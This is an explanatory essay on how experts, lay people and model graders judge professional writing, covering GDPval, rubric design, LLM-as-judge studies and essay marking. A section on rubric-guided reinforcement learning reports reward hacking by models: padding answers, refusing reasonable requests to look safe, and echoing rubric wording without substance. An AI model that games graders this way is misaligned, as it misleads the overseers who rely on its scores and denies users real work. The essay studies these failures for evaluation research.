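Coverage favours vague criteria. A criterion such as "The memo is complete" would match every omission a lawyer could name, but a lay grader could apply it to Memo S and not notice the missing exclusivity clause. A criticism should therefore count as covered only if the criterion would lead a grader without the lawyer's knowledge to the same objection.

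## How expert grading works and where it fails

Researchers often test lay graders and generated rubrics against expert judgement, so any fault in that judgement carries over into the results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, is a detailed example of expert grading. It compares work by language models with work by professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and experts graded models on a public subset of 220.

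### An hour or more per comparison

The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and averaged 14 years. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI recruited more experts from the same occupations to do the grading.

A grader receives the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables, with ties allowed. In one task reproduced on Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster for *GDPval*, a golf club concierge must turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF that tells colleagues how to enter reservations. A careful grader would have to read the PDF and check every step against the notes.

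The average comparison took over an hour. Experts needed 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, while a professional needed 404 minutes to do the task. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is roughly a year's work for one person.

The blinding was only partial, because OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who recognised a machine's habits could have judged the work more harshly because of them, as the writers judging fiction may have done, or more favourably.

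Graders also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers sorted these explanations by the main reason given. Claude, Grok and Gemini lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. These reasons are useful to developers, but each comparison received at most one label, so a deliverable with both a wrong total and an ugly chart was counted under only one of those problems.

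A loss doesn't show how bad the work was. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the reviewer disagreed with the first grader and thought GPT-5's work was better.

### What 71% agreement means

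To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score each choice as 1 if the expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores *H*₁ and *H*₂,

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two experts score 1 if they pick the same side, 0 if they pick opposite sides, and 0.5 if one picks a side and the other calls a tie. The average agreement was 70.8%.

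If chance agreement were 50%, 71% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.4, but chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two experts who each picked its work at random one time in eight would agree in 78% of cases (⅛² + ⅞²). Consistent with this, agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable for scores with a middle value, although weighted kappa can handle such scores.

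Disagreement also distorts the win rates. Suppose one deliverable in every pair is better and each expert independently picks it 82% of the time. Two experts would then agree in about 70% of cases (0.82² + 0.18²), close to the real figure. A model that produced the better deliverable in 20% of its comparisons would win 31% of them, because it would win 82% of those comparisons and 18% of the rest. A model that produced the better one in 80% would win 69%. Random disagreement therefore raises the win rates of weak models and lowers those of strong ones, and adding experts doesn't help if the researchers simply average all the choices. In practice the distortion is probably smaller, since experts are likely to disagree most about pairs that are nearly equal.

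OpenAI's automated grader, a version of GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time by the same formula, compared with 71% agreement between experts. If 50% agreement is expected by chance, the grader achieved only about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. A program could also exceed 71%: in the example above, one that always picked the better deliverable would agree with individual experts 82% of the time.

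### Credit for layout

GDPval's win rates varied widely with file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports, from an OpenAI chart, that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the deliverable was plain text, 46% for PDFs, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5 won 22% for plain text and 36% for Excel files.

The Decoder, a news site, suggests that layout and visual design influenced the experts, so models earned credit for neat formatting even when the content was no better. OpenAI gives no reason for the pattern. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to differ from the others in occupation and type. The models may simply have been worse at those tasks.

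An experiment with GPT-5 gives the interpretation some support. The researchers prompted the model to convert its files to images and check them for formatting faults before submitting its work. The new prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, reduced the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors from 86% to 64%, and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. But the researchers also used the prompt to tell GPT-5 to check its work for correctness and avoid padding, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain in win rate.

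Layout deserves some credit. The golf club asked for a professionally branded, easy-to-follow PDF, so black squares would be a real fault in it. But graders might prefer a handsome spreadsheet to a plain one with better figures. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that little is known about how GDPval gets experts to judge as a paying customer would, and not by superficial features. The Remote Labor Index, another benchmark in the review, explicitly tells evaluators to take the perspective of a reasonable client.

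### Scores since the launch

GDPval scores have risen quickly since September 2025, but they don't all count the same thing.

| Date | Model | Score | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Wins and ties |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | Wins and ties |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Unclear whether ties are included |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 88.1% | Points on a rubric |

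Brand and Burnham show that the gap between two models can depend heavily on how ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. The gap is 3 percentage points if ties count as successes and 10 if they don't. It is unclear how many experts judge each comparison in these later tests.

The April figure comes from Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which also lists 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If experts pick the better deliverable 82% of the time, a model whose work was always better would win 82% of comparisons. GPT-5.5's 84.9% is higher than that, so either ties make up part of it or experts agree more often when the model's work is clearly better.

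The November figure is a rubric score, not a win rate. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *MKA*, had a model grader apply GDPval's published rubrics to Gemini 4 Carbon's work. When they removed the tool that lets Carbon view images, including its own finished pages, the score was practically unchanged at 88.2%. Either Carbon formats its files well without seeing them, or the rubrics give little weight to how the pages look.

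### Three drafts in a known order

GDPval has no independent record of which deliverable is better, but the legal drafts that Yang and colleagues generated for 30 tasks have an intended order, with three levels of quality. The instructions for each level applied that level's standard to six qualities: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer with over 30 years' practice considered the differences between levels realistic. When GPT-5.4 compared drafts from neighbouring levels, it picked the one intended to be better in 69 and 67 out of 100 pairs. Other ways of creating the drafts raised this rate to as much as 90%, but the researchers didn't use them because they wanted to avoid making the comparisons too easy.

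The lawyers alternated between methods, scoring three drafts with a rubric for one task and comparing three drafts in every possible pair for the next. Comparison led by 66.9% to 54.2% in individual judgements, and the lead became much larger when the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements on each task into a single ranking. The average Spearman rank correlation between these rankings and the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

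With three drafts, swapping two adjacent drafts lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. An average of 0.90 is equivalent to 24 tasks in exactly the intended order and six with one such swap, so the comparisons recovered the order almost completely. The rubrics did little better than a random ranking, which would average 0.

Combining judgements helps because random mistakes cancel out. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each had an independent 66.9% chance of picking the higher level, a majority of 17 would pick it 93% of the time. But a mistake that most lawyers share doesn't cancel out, and combining their judgements only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

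Length is the likeliest source of such a mistake, because the higher-level draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. When the researchers reversed the lengths, the lawyers' preference for the "excellent" draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues base their estimate of the role of length on these two figures, dividing the original advantage into a part *L* that goes with length and a remainder *Q*:

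before = 50% + *Q* + *L*

after = 50% + *Q* − *L*

This gives 13.3 points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*, so about a third of the advantage remains once length is balanced. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 57%. The longer drafts may also have been better.

### Why comparison was faster

The lawyers took less than half as long to compare two drafts as to score one with a rubric. Both methods used three drafts per task, so by the last of the three comparisons, a lawyer had already seen both texts. Scoring with a rubric required looking for evidence on each criterion, and one task had 26 criteria.

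The lawyers probably also skimmed. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, but in half of the comparisons the longer draft had at least 595 more words than the shorter one, and those extra words alone would take over two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as favouring the longer draft may account for some of the time saved.

GDPval's experts spent over an hour on a comparison but didn't agree much more often than the lawyers did. Two GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time, and a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases. There is little sign here that more time makes experts agree, though the two percentages measure different things. GDPval's experts may well have needed the hour, since their tasks involved more files and larger deliverables.

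### What a constructed order leaves out

Real drafts usually mix strengths and weaknesses. Memo S is precise about the deadline but incomplete, and a rival might cover every clause vaguely. Yang and colleagues raised or lowered all six qualities together, so the lawyers didn't have to decide which quality mattered more. The researchers tested mixed drafts only with model graders, and comparison again did better than rubrics.

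The six qualities do not include legal or factual accuracy. If an "excellent" draft gave the wrong filing date and a "good" one gave the right date, a rubric that preferred the "good" draft would be counted as failing. The rubrics may therefore have done poorly in part because they caught errors that the intended order did not account for.

The order also reflects the instructions given to the model, which it didn't always follow. The researchers generated 50 versions of each draft at each level, and some of the "good" versions may have been better than some of the "excellent" ones. If so, even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

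The advantage of comparison was smallest among the most senior lawyers, but there were few of them and their results varied widely. They may have judged the drafts by qualities the instructions didn't vary.

### What experts weigh

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people with degrees and work experience in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. These experts compared pairs of answers and gave reasons for their choices. The questions came from Reddit, where people had asked for simple explanations or for help from historians. Some pairs contained two human answers, and others contained one human answer and one from GPT-3, a model that is now obsolete.

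On average across the fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time. The figure was 90% in both economics and law but only 24.4% in history, where the questions were the most complex and the human answers the longest. Only one expert in law and two in economics judged the answers, ten pairs each, so the 90% could easily reflect personal taste.

Agreement between experts was highest in history, with a kappa of 0.65, followed by biology at 0.52, physics at 0.50 and economics at 0.40. It was lower when one answer came from GPT-3 than when both came from people. Xu and colleagues argue that experts disagree because they weigh an answer's many qualities differently, not because one of them has failed. They recommend grading qualities such as factual accuracy and completeness separately.

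The researchers analysed 50 of the experts' justifications and 50 from lay graders in an earlier study of WebGPT, a system that searched the web before answering. Factual accuracy came up in 36 of the expert justifications and 20 of the lay ones. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 expert justifications and 6 lay ones, while lay graders more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, which is reasonable for answers meant for beginners. However, the two groups judged answers to different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much, so they had more room to mention accuracy.

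One expert's justification shows how an expert can give credit for completeness too readily. The question was why men go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The human answer said the cause was unsettled and offered one theory, involving hormones and tension in the scalp. GPT-3 gave two causes: hormones, and exposure to the sun and other environmental factors. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered both causes, but added that 95% of cases come from an inherited condition. By that account, the expert gave GPT-3 credit for a second cause that explains little.

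The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question for $3.25, or $6.50 to $13 an hour. Yang and colleagues, by comparison, valued their lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they recruited them. Both groups count as experts, but they differ greatly in experience and in their incentive to read carefully.

### Near-unanimity on narrow criteria

Experts agree almost perfectly when the questions are narrow enough. MKA, the benchmark Singh and colleagues introduced in November 2026, contains 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts, maps and scans. Its rubrics average 71 criteria per task. Three domain experts, who didn't know which model had done the work, independently marked criteria as pass or fail for one deliverable on each of 50 tasks.

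In Singh and colleagues' study, two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval. Both studies used the same agreement formula, so the formula doesn't explain the difference. Chance doesn't explain it either, since random verdicts with the same pass rate would have agreed 57.6% of the time. The study's model grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts.

Their explanation is that the criteria are objective, factual checks. Each criterion gives a value the deliverable should contain and the allowed deviation, or names a required field or format. An expert only has to check whether the deliverable matches. In GDPval, by contrast, an expert has to weigh a missing field against a clearer chart, and experts may reasonably disagree.

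The selection of criteria may also have raised the 99.8% agreement figure. The experts graded only criteria weighted 3 to 5 on a five-point scale, and the researchers removed some redundant checks that good deliverables had passed. The figure may not apply to minor formatting points, where tastes could differ more. The result is still remarkable, because if every disagreement were a careless slip, each expert would have made only about one slip per thousand verdicts.

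High agreement on each criterion doesn't prove that the total score measures quality. Three lawyers would all confirm that Memo S gives 30 June as the deadline and doesn't explain the exclusivity clause. They could still disagree about whether the memo is fit to send, because one considers the clause a detail and another considers it the main issue. The checklist weights the two items equally, at 5 points each, and the lawyers' agreement about the items isn't evidence that this weighting is right.

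Narrow criteria thus move the hardest judgement from the graders to the rubric's author. For MKA, one professional wrote each task and its rubric, and a second with the same kind of job reviewed it. The 99.8% figure doesn't measure whether another author would have chosen different criteria or weights.

Researchers could test a rubric's validity by comparing its scores with rankings of the same deliverables by other experts who have not seen the rubric. They should not expect a perfect match, since in the study by Arnal and colleagues, even the same expert's checklist and overall ranking disagreed on about one pair in six. Researchers could also ask two professionals to write rubrics for the same task independently, then score the same deliverables with both. If the two rubrics produced different rankings, the graders' agreement on each criterion would be weak evidence of which deliverable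 was better.

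## Model graders as substitutes for experts

Expert grading is expensive mainly because it takes so much of the expert's time, and a model grader needs very little of that time. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), GPT-4o graded about 4,160 picture captions for $11.67, plus a day of programming. Grading the same captions took three graduate students an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480.

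The saving from using a model grader is worthwhile only if its grades can replace an expert's. A language model was trained on more text about law and nutrition than any lay grader has read, but it may still grade as a lay grader would, by fluency, detail and layout.

### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of experts and lay users. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each judged 25 pairs of answers to questions in their own field. GPT-4 and ten lay users per field judged the same pairs. GPT-4 and the two models that wrote the answers are now obsolete, so the study's figures are only of historical interest.

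| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

If chance agreement is 50%, GPT-4's agreement with experts exceeded chance by only about half as much as the experts' agreement with each other did. For GDPval's later automated grader, the proportion was about three quarters. GPT-4 agreed more with the lay users than with the experts. Telling it to act as an expert brought its judgments slightly closer to the experts', but every GPT-4 figure is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with a sample of 25 pairs. If that was the sample size, the instruction made a net difference of one pair in each comparison.

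The written explanations show more clearly what GPT-4 missed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had, based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and repeated details from the question or the answers. It also tended to equate clarity with detail. The experts sometimes wanted detail too, but they considered how much a client could use. One psychologist praised a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information might cause needless worry.

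Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 resembled lay users because developers had trained it largely on lay people's preferences. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

### What model graders agree about

Organisations that don't trust a single model grader can use several and treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that graders often agree because they respond to the same surface cues, such as formatting and a confident tone. They had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade texts that 32 models wrote for 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese.

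The graders ranked the 32 models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between two graders' scores for single texts averaged only 0.72. The models were fairly easy to rank because the weakest group averaged about 3 out of 10 and the strongest about 6. Averaging over 100 tasks also cancels many errors. A company can therefore trust model graders more when choosing a drafting tool than when checking each memo before it goes out.

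One task was to write an investment pitch for an education start-up in China after 2021. The pitch forecast 300% annual growth in revenue from after-school tutoring, although China had banned for-profit school tutoring in 2021. Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3, praising its format and professional tone, and neither mentioned the ban.

A lay grader could easily miss the ban through ignorance. The model graders may have known about it and not used the knowledge. To draw such knowledge out, Song and colleagues designed a procedure with four steps, which each grader follows separately:

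1. State what an expert would know about this kind of task, including its standards and common mistakes.
2. List the surface features that might sway the grade.
3. Write a rubric for the task.
4. Score each criterion, citing evidence from the text.

Under this procedure, Claude lowered the pitch's score to 6.5, citing revenue figures that didn't add up and the ban. GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9.

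The average correlation between graders fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 on texts by Qwen3-235B, the two models in this test. Song and colleagues conclude that the original agreement was largely superficial. But each grader both recalled its knowledge and wrote its own rubric instead of using a shared one, so the procedure changed two things at once. Graders with different rubrics measure different things, so they would agree less even if they all knew the same facts.

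A further test suggests that the separate rubrics caused much of the fall. The researchers gave all the graders the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and let them write their own criteria underneath. The correlations were 0.54 and 0.70, close to the original figures. Their average was 0.62, compared with 0.24 in the same test when the rubrics were entirely separate. The paper divides this increase by the final figure to claim that rubric structure accounts for 62% of agreement. The headings are very general, so a panel of model graders may look reliable mainly because they all received the same general criteria.

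The effect of the four steps differed by field. Agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, but fell by 0.06 in literature, with finance and politics in between. Song and colleagues explain that education and academic writing have established standards, such as citation conventions, which different graders recall in much the same way. Graders have no such standard for deciding whether a Gothic story needs more dread or more psychological ambiguity.

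The explanation makes sense, but the figures are puzzling because agreement fell by no more than 0.06 in any of these fields, yet by about 0.18 overall at the same setting. Pooling texts from different fields can change a correlation, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other, but the differences between fields need replication.

The graders also agreed less about texts by better models. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that surface cues are enough to identify bad writing but not to judge good writing. It could also be a statistical effect, since measured agreement tends to fall when a model's texts are all of similar quality. That would explain why agreement was also among the lowest for texts by the weakest model, which averaged 1.2 out of 10.

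The study has no human grades, so it can't show that the new procedure is more accurate. The pitch shows that asking for domain knowledge can expose a fatal error, but not how often it does so, or how often it leads a grader to invent one.

### Clearer criteria without closer agreement with people

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clearer wording makes model graders agree more with people as well as with each other. They used five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and three collections that people had already graded: news summaries rated by experts, HealthBench answers judged by physicians, and conversations rated by annotators.

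The researchers split each rubric into small criteria and found the ones the model graders disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those criteria, using the graders' reasons but no human grades. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way.

Han and Kim measured agreement between the model graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of graders. On the news summaries, alpha rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting the other criteria left alpha at 0.57, so it mattered which criteria the editor clarified. The graders' rank correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.49. On the health answers and conversations, neither kind of agreement changed enough to count as an effect under the rules the researchers had set in advance.

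The renewal memo shows how graders can agree more with each other without getting closer to an expert's judgment. Suppose a criterion says the memo must "present the deadline clearly", and graders disagree about whether a date in the last paragraph counts. An editor can end the disagreement by requiring the date in the first paragraph. But the lawyer who wrote the criterion may have wanted the memo to explain what happens if the manufacturer misses the date. The disagreement shows that the wording is ambiguous, but not what the lawyer meant. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then settling their meaning with a few human grades or the original instructions.

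The results don't rule out a small benefit. On the summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the change in correlation with experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021. On HealthBench, the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the graded items, so even a large improvement on those items would have had little effect on the total.

A preliminary check found a different kind of error. Under one HealthBench criterion, an answer fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an answer made up entirely of such questions and correctly explained that it should fail, but recorded a pass. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also passed it, so two graders from different companies agreed on the wrong verdict.

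### Four experts and a structured analysis

A developer who relies on model graders may also make a product worse for experts while its scores improve. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested two ways of having a model analyse a collection of 758 documents from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. In the simple version, the model wrote its analysis in one go. In the structured version, it followed set steps, such as identifying unstated assumptions, looking for what was missing and challenging its own conclusions.

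Graders based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured version 15.6% to 32.0% higher. The difference was 9.4% to 25.3% for GPT-5.2 graders and 7.6% to 26.9% for GLM-5 graders. Models from two families still preferred the structured version in 96.2% of pairs when they had no criteria, so the rubric wasn't responsible.

Four domain experts compared the simple and structured versions without knowing which was which. Two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

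The model graders rewarded the structured version most for stating hidden assumptions. The experts who preferred the simple version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. Assumptions that specialist documents leave unstated are often ones every specialist already knows, so an analysis that states them can seem insightful to an educated outsider but tell a surgeon nothing new. In this respect, the model graders behaved like well-read lay graders.

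Four experts are too few to show which version most experts would prefer. One of the four favoured the structured version, so the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to 81%. The sample is better evidence on whether experts favour the structured version almost unanimously, as the models did. If each expert had a 96.2% chance of choosing it, the chance that at most one of four would do so is about 1 in 5,000. This comparison is rough because the experts gave overall verdicts, while the models judged individual pairs.

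The explanation for the split is less certain than the split itself because it rests on two people's comments. With four experts for three fields, differences between fields may also be hard to tell apart from differences in personal taste.

### Marking university essays

University essays allow much larger tests because examiners already mark them. In ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a University of Cambridge project, models assigned essays to the same degree class (a British band of marks, such as a first, a 2:1 or a 2:2) as human examiners in 35% to 63% of cases, depending on the university.

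According to the University of Cambridge, the test used 761 psychology essays by 125 students from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that the models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model gave an essay the same or a similar mark when it graded it again, and the models' marks were much closer to each other's than to the examiners'. The models were therefore reliable, but they applied a somewhat different standard from the examiners.

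Part of that standard was style. ThePrint reports that longer essays with more complex vocabulary and sentences got higher marks. 24tv.ua's *ИИ не способен адекватно оценивать тексты, написанные человеком*, a Russian-language news report, adds that human examiners didn't reward these features in the same way. It reports 63% agreement with examiners at Cambridge and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

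The models also pulled marks towards the middle. An essay that an examiner gave 75 typically got a few points less from a model, and one given 50 got a few points more. In its announcement of the results, ai@cam (2026) says that the models often misjudged the best and worst work. The percentage of essays that a model and an examiner put in the same class can hide this fault. If examiners gave half of all essays a 2:1, a program that gave every essay a 2:1 would match them half the time.

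Some of the pull towards the middle would appear with a second human examiner too. Examiners make mistakes, and an essay with a very high mark has probably benefited from one. If two examiners have the same average and spread of marks, the second mark to expect is

expected second mark = average + *r* × (first mark − average)

where *r* is the correlation between them. With an average of 62 and a correlation of 0.6, an essay that the first examiner gave 75 would get about 70 from the second, and an essay with 50 would get about 55. A fair test of a model grader therefore compares it with a second examiner who marks the same essays without seeing the first mark.

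Smith, Shore and Francis found a similar pattern when two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays on seven criteria. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports that ChatGPT inflated the marks of weak essays and lowered those of strong ones. Overall marks were fairly close to the examiners' on average, but marks on individual criteria differed considerably. A model that gives 10 points too many for structure and 10 too few for argument will produce the right total but misleading feedback about what the student should work on.

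Model graders are not always consistent. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five older models mark 67 Italian psychology essays three times each. Agreement across repeated gradings was typically below 0.30 on Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with human markers was also low and not statistically significant. Newer models might also struggle with this rubric, because two of its four criteria, originality and feasibility, leave much to the marker's judgement.

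The type of assignment also matters. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, compared models with human markers on structured exam questions, essays and scientific plots. They conclude that the validity of a model's marks depends on how far the work can be marked against explicit criteria. This fits the MKA result, where the criteria were narrow and the model grader nearly always matched the experts. A model grader can come close to an expert when an expert has already put the necessary knowledge into the rubric. When the criteria are broad, the model has to supply that knowledge and judge how much each point matters, and its grades are less dependable.

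Results from one organisation may also not apply to another. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A law firm would need to compare a model grader's grades with its own lawyers' grades on its own memos, and repeat the test after changing the model or the instructions.

### When writers know that a model will grade them

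The students and professionals in these tests weren't writing for a model grader, and people may write differently for one. Almog and colleagues measured this in November 2024. They paid 208 online workers to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures. The workers knew that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and they earned $1 for each caption in the top 30%. The researchers told about half of them that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the rest that a person would. ChatGPT and people then graded all the captions on a scale from 0 to 9.

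| | Told a person would grade | Told ChatGPT would grade |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average score from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average score from people | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. ChatGPT gave their captions lower scores, while people gave them slightly higher ones.

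Length accounts for the disagreement. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's score by about 1 point with human graders and 0.5 with ChatGPT, so favouring length isn't peculiar to model graders. Captions were 22 characters longer when the worker expected ChatGPT to grade them, which should have added about 0.22 points to their human scores. The difference was only 0.10, so at the same length these captions scored about 0.12 points lower.

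Captions with pasted text tended to score higher, so pasting doesn't explain the lower quality. The workers may instead have cared less about impressing a machine. They said a high score from ChatGPT would please them less than one from a person (4.09 versus 4.41 out of 5).

Captions have little in common with legal memos, where extra length also takes more of the reader's time. The experiment took about 75 minutes on average, so it measures how workers reacted to the idea of a model grader, not what they would learn from months of its grades. An employee whose bonus depended on those grades would have time to learn which phrases and layouts earn points.

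### Training a model on rubric scores

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a language model writes several drafts for each request, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write like the drafts that scored best. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward for a draft as a weighted sum of its scores on the criteria. This is almost the same calculation as a checklist score, so if the checklist is faulty, what the model learns will be too. The survey mentions DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 as models whose developers report training with such criteria.

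A grader bias too small to matter much when grading a single memo can determine what a model learns in training. Suppose a grader gives a renewal memo 5 points for the correct deadline and, unintentionally, half a point for each extra paragraph of sensible advice. Early in training, the model writes eight drafts, and none contains the deadline. The drafts then differ in score only because some are longer, so training favours length. If this happens often enough, the model learns to add ten paragraphs, which earn as much as the deadline would.

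Developers usually limit such effects with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

A larger β leaves less room to exploit the grader, but also less room to improve.

Shan and Shao describe three ways models exploit the wording of a rubric. A model can pad an answer to satisfy a criterion such as completeness. It can gain points on one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing reasonable requests in order to look safe. It can also echo the rubric, for example by writing in a memo that all key dates were considered without giving any. They treat over-optimisation in general as well established, and this classification as their own synthesis of earlier work.

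Direct evidence about rubrics as targets is still limited. Skalnes and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an editing experiment that involved no training. Answers revised to pass model-written rubrics became nearly 50% longer, with little or no gain on physicians' criteria.

In a small test, Song and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3 8B, on preferences from ordinary model grading and another on preferences from their four-step procedure. Quality peaked after 400 training steps and then declined with the ordinary preferences, but held up until step 1,200 with the four-step ones. The researchers call the result preliminary. The study also had no human grades, so it's unclear how well its measure of quality reflects what an expert would value.

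One proposed remedy is to make the criteria more specific as training continues, which helps only if the new criteria are right. Shan and Shao describe EvoLM, a 2026 system whose rubrics began with vague instructions to ensure mathematical accuracy and later included the correct answer and how to derive it. For the renewal memo, this would mean replacing "covers the key dates" with "gives 30 June as the deadline for notice".

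Another remedy is to leave some checks to ordinary software. A 2025 method called RLCF combines a checklist for each request with general criteria and small programs that verify parts of the answer. A program could confirm that a memo contains the figure $24,000, and polished writing wouldn't affect the result, but the program couldn't assess whether the memo's recommendation makes sense.

Shan and Shao also suggest rewarding a model under several plausible wordings of the same rubric, so that a trick that works with one wording earns less overall. For systems in which the grader changes during training, they propose scoring a fixed set of answers at intervals:

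drift = 1 − (correlation between current scores and original scores)

If drift rises, the grader is no longer applying the criteria as it did at the start, and the developer should have people check the grader or write a new rubric. Nobody has validated this measure. It would also miss a bias present from the start, since a grader that has always rewarded longer outputs would show no drift.

Developers can check for that kind of bias by comparing rubric scores with human preferences during training. For professional writing, those preferences should come from domain experts. A second model grader is a weaker check because it may favour the same surface features as the first, in which case both scores would rise together. If a law firm's drafting model keeps gaining points but lawyers who grade a sample of its memos see no improvement, the firm should stop training and examine what is earning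 the extra points.

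## How grading changes the gains reported for professional writing

In most experiments on AI and writing, some people do a task with a language model, others do it without one, and graders score both sets of texts. The measured gain is the difference between the two groups' scores. Graders who disagree about what makes a memo good can therefore disagree about whether the model helped, even if they read the same memos.

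### A score with two weights

Suppose that the quality of a text has two parts. Substance is how correct, complete and useful the text is, and presentation is how well it reads and looks. A simple model of a grade is

score = *a* × substance + *b* × presentation + noise

where *a* and *b* are the weights the grader gives to the two parts, and noise is chance variation between gradings. If noise has nothing to do with who used AI, it cancels out over many texts, and

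measured gain = *a* × (change in substance) + *b* × (change in presentation)

Lay graders tend to give presentation more weight because they often can't check substance. In the table, which uses invented weights, a lay grader gives 0.3 to substance and 0.7 to presentation, while an expert gives 0.8 to substance and 0.2 to presentation.

| What AI does to the texts | Gain, lay grader | Gain, expert |
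|---|---|---|
| Substance −0.2, presentation +0.5 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| Substance +0.5, presentation unchanged | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| Both +0.5 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

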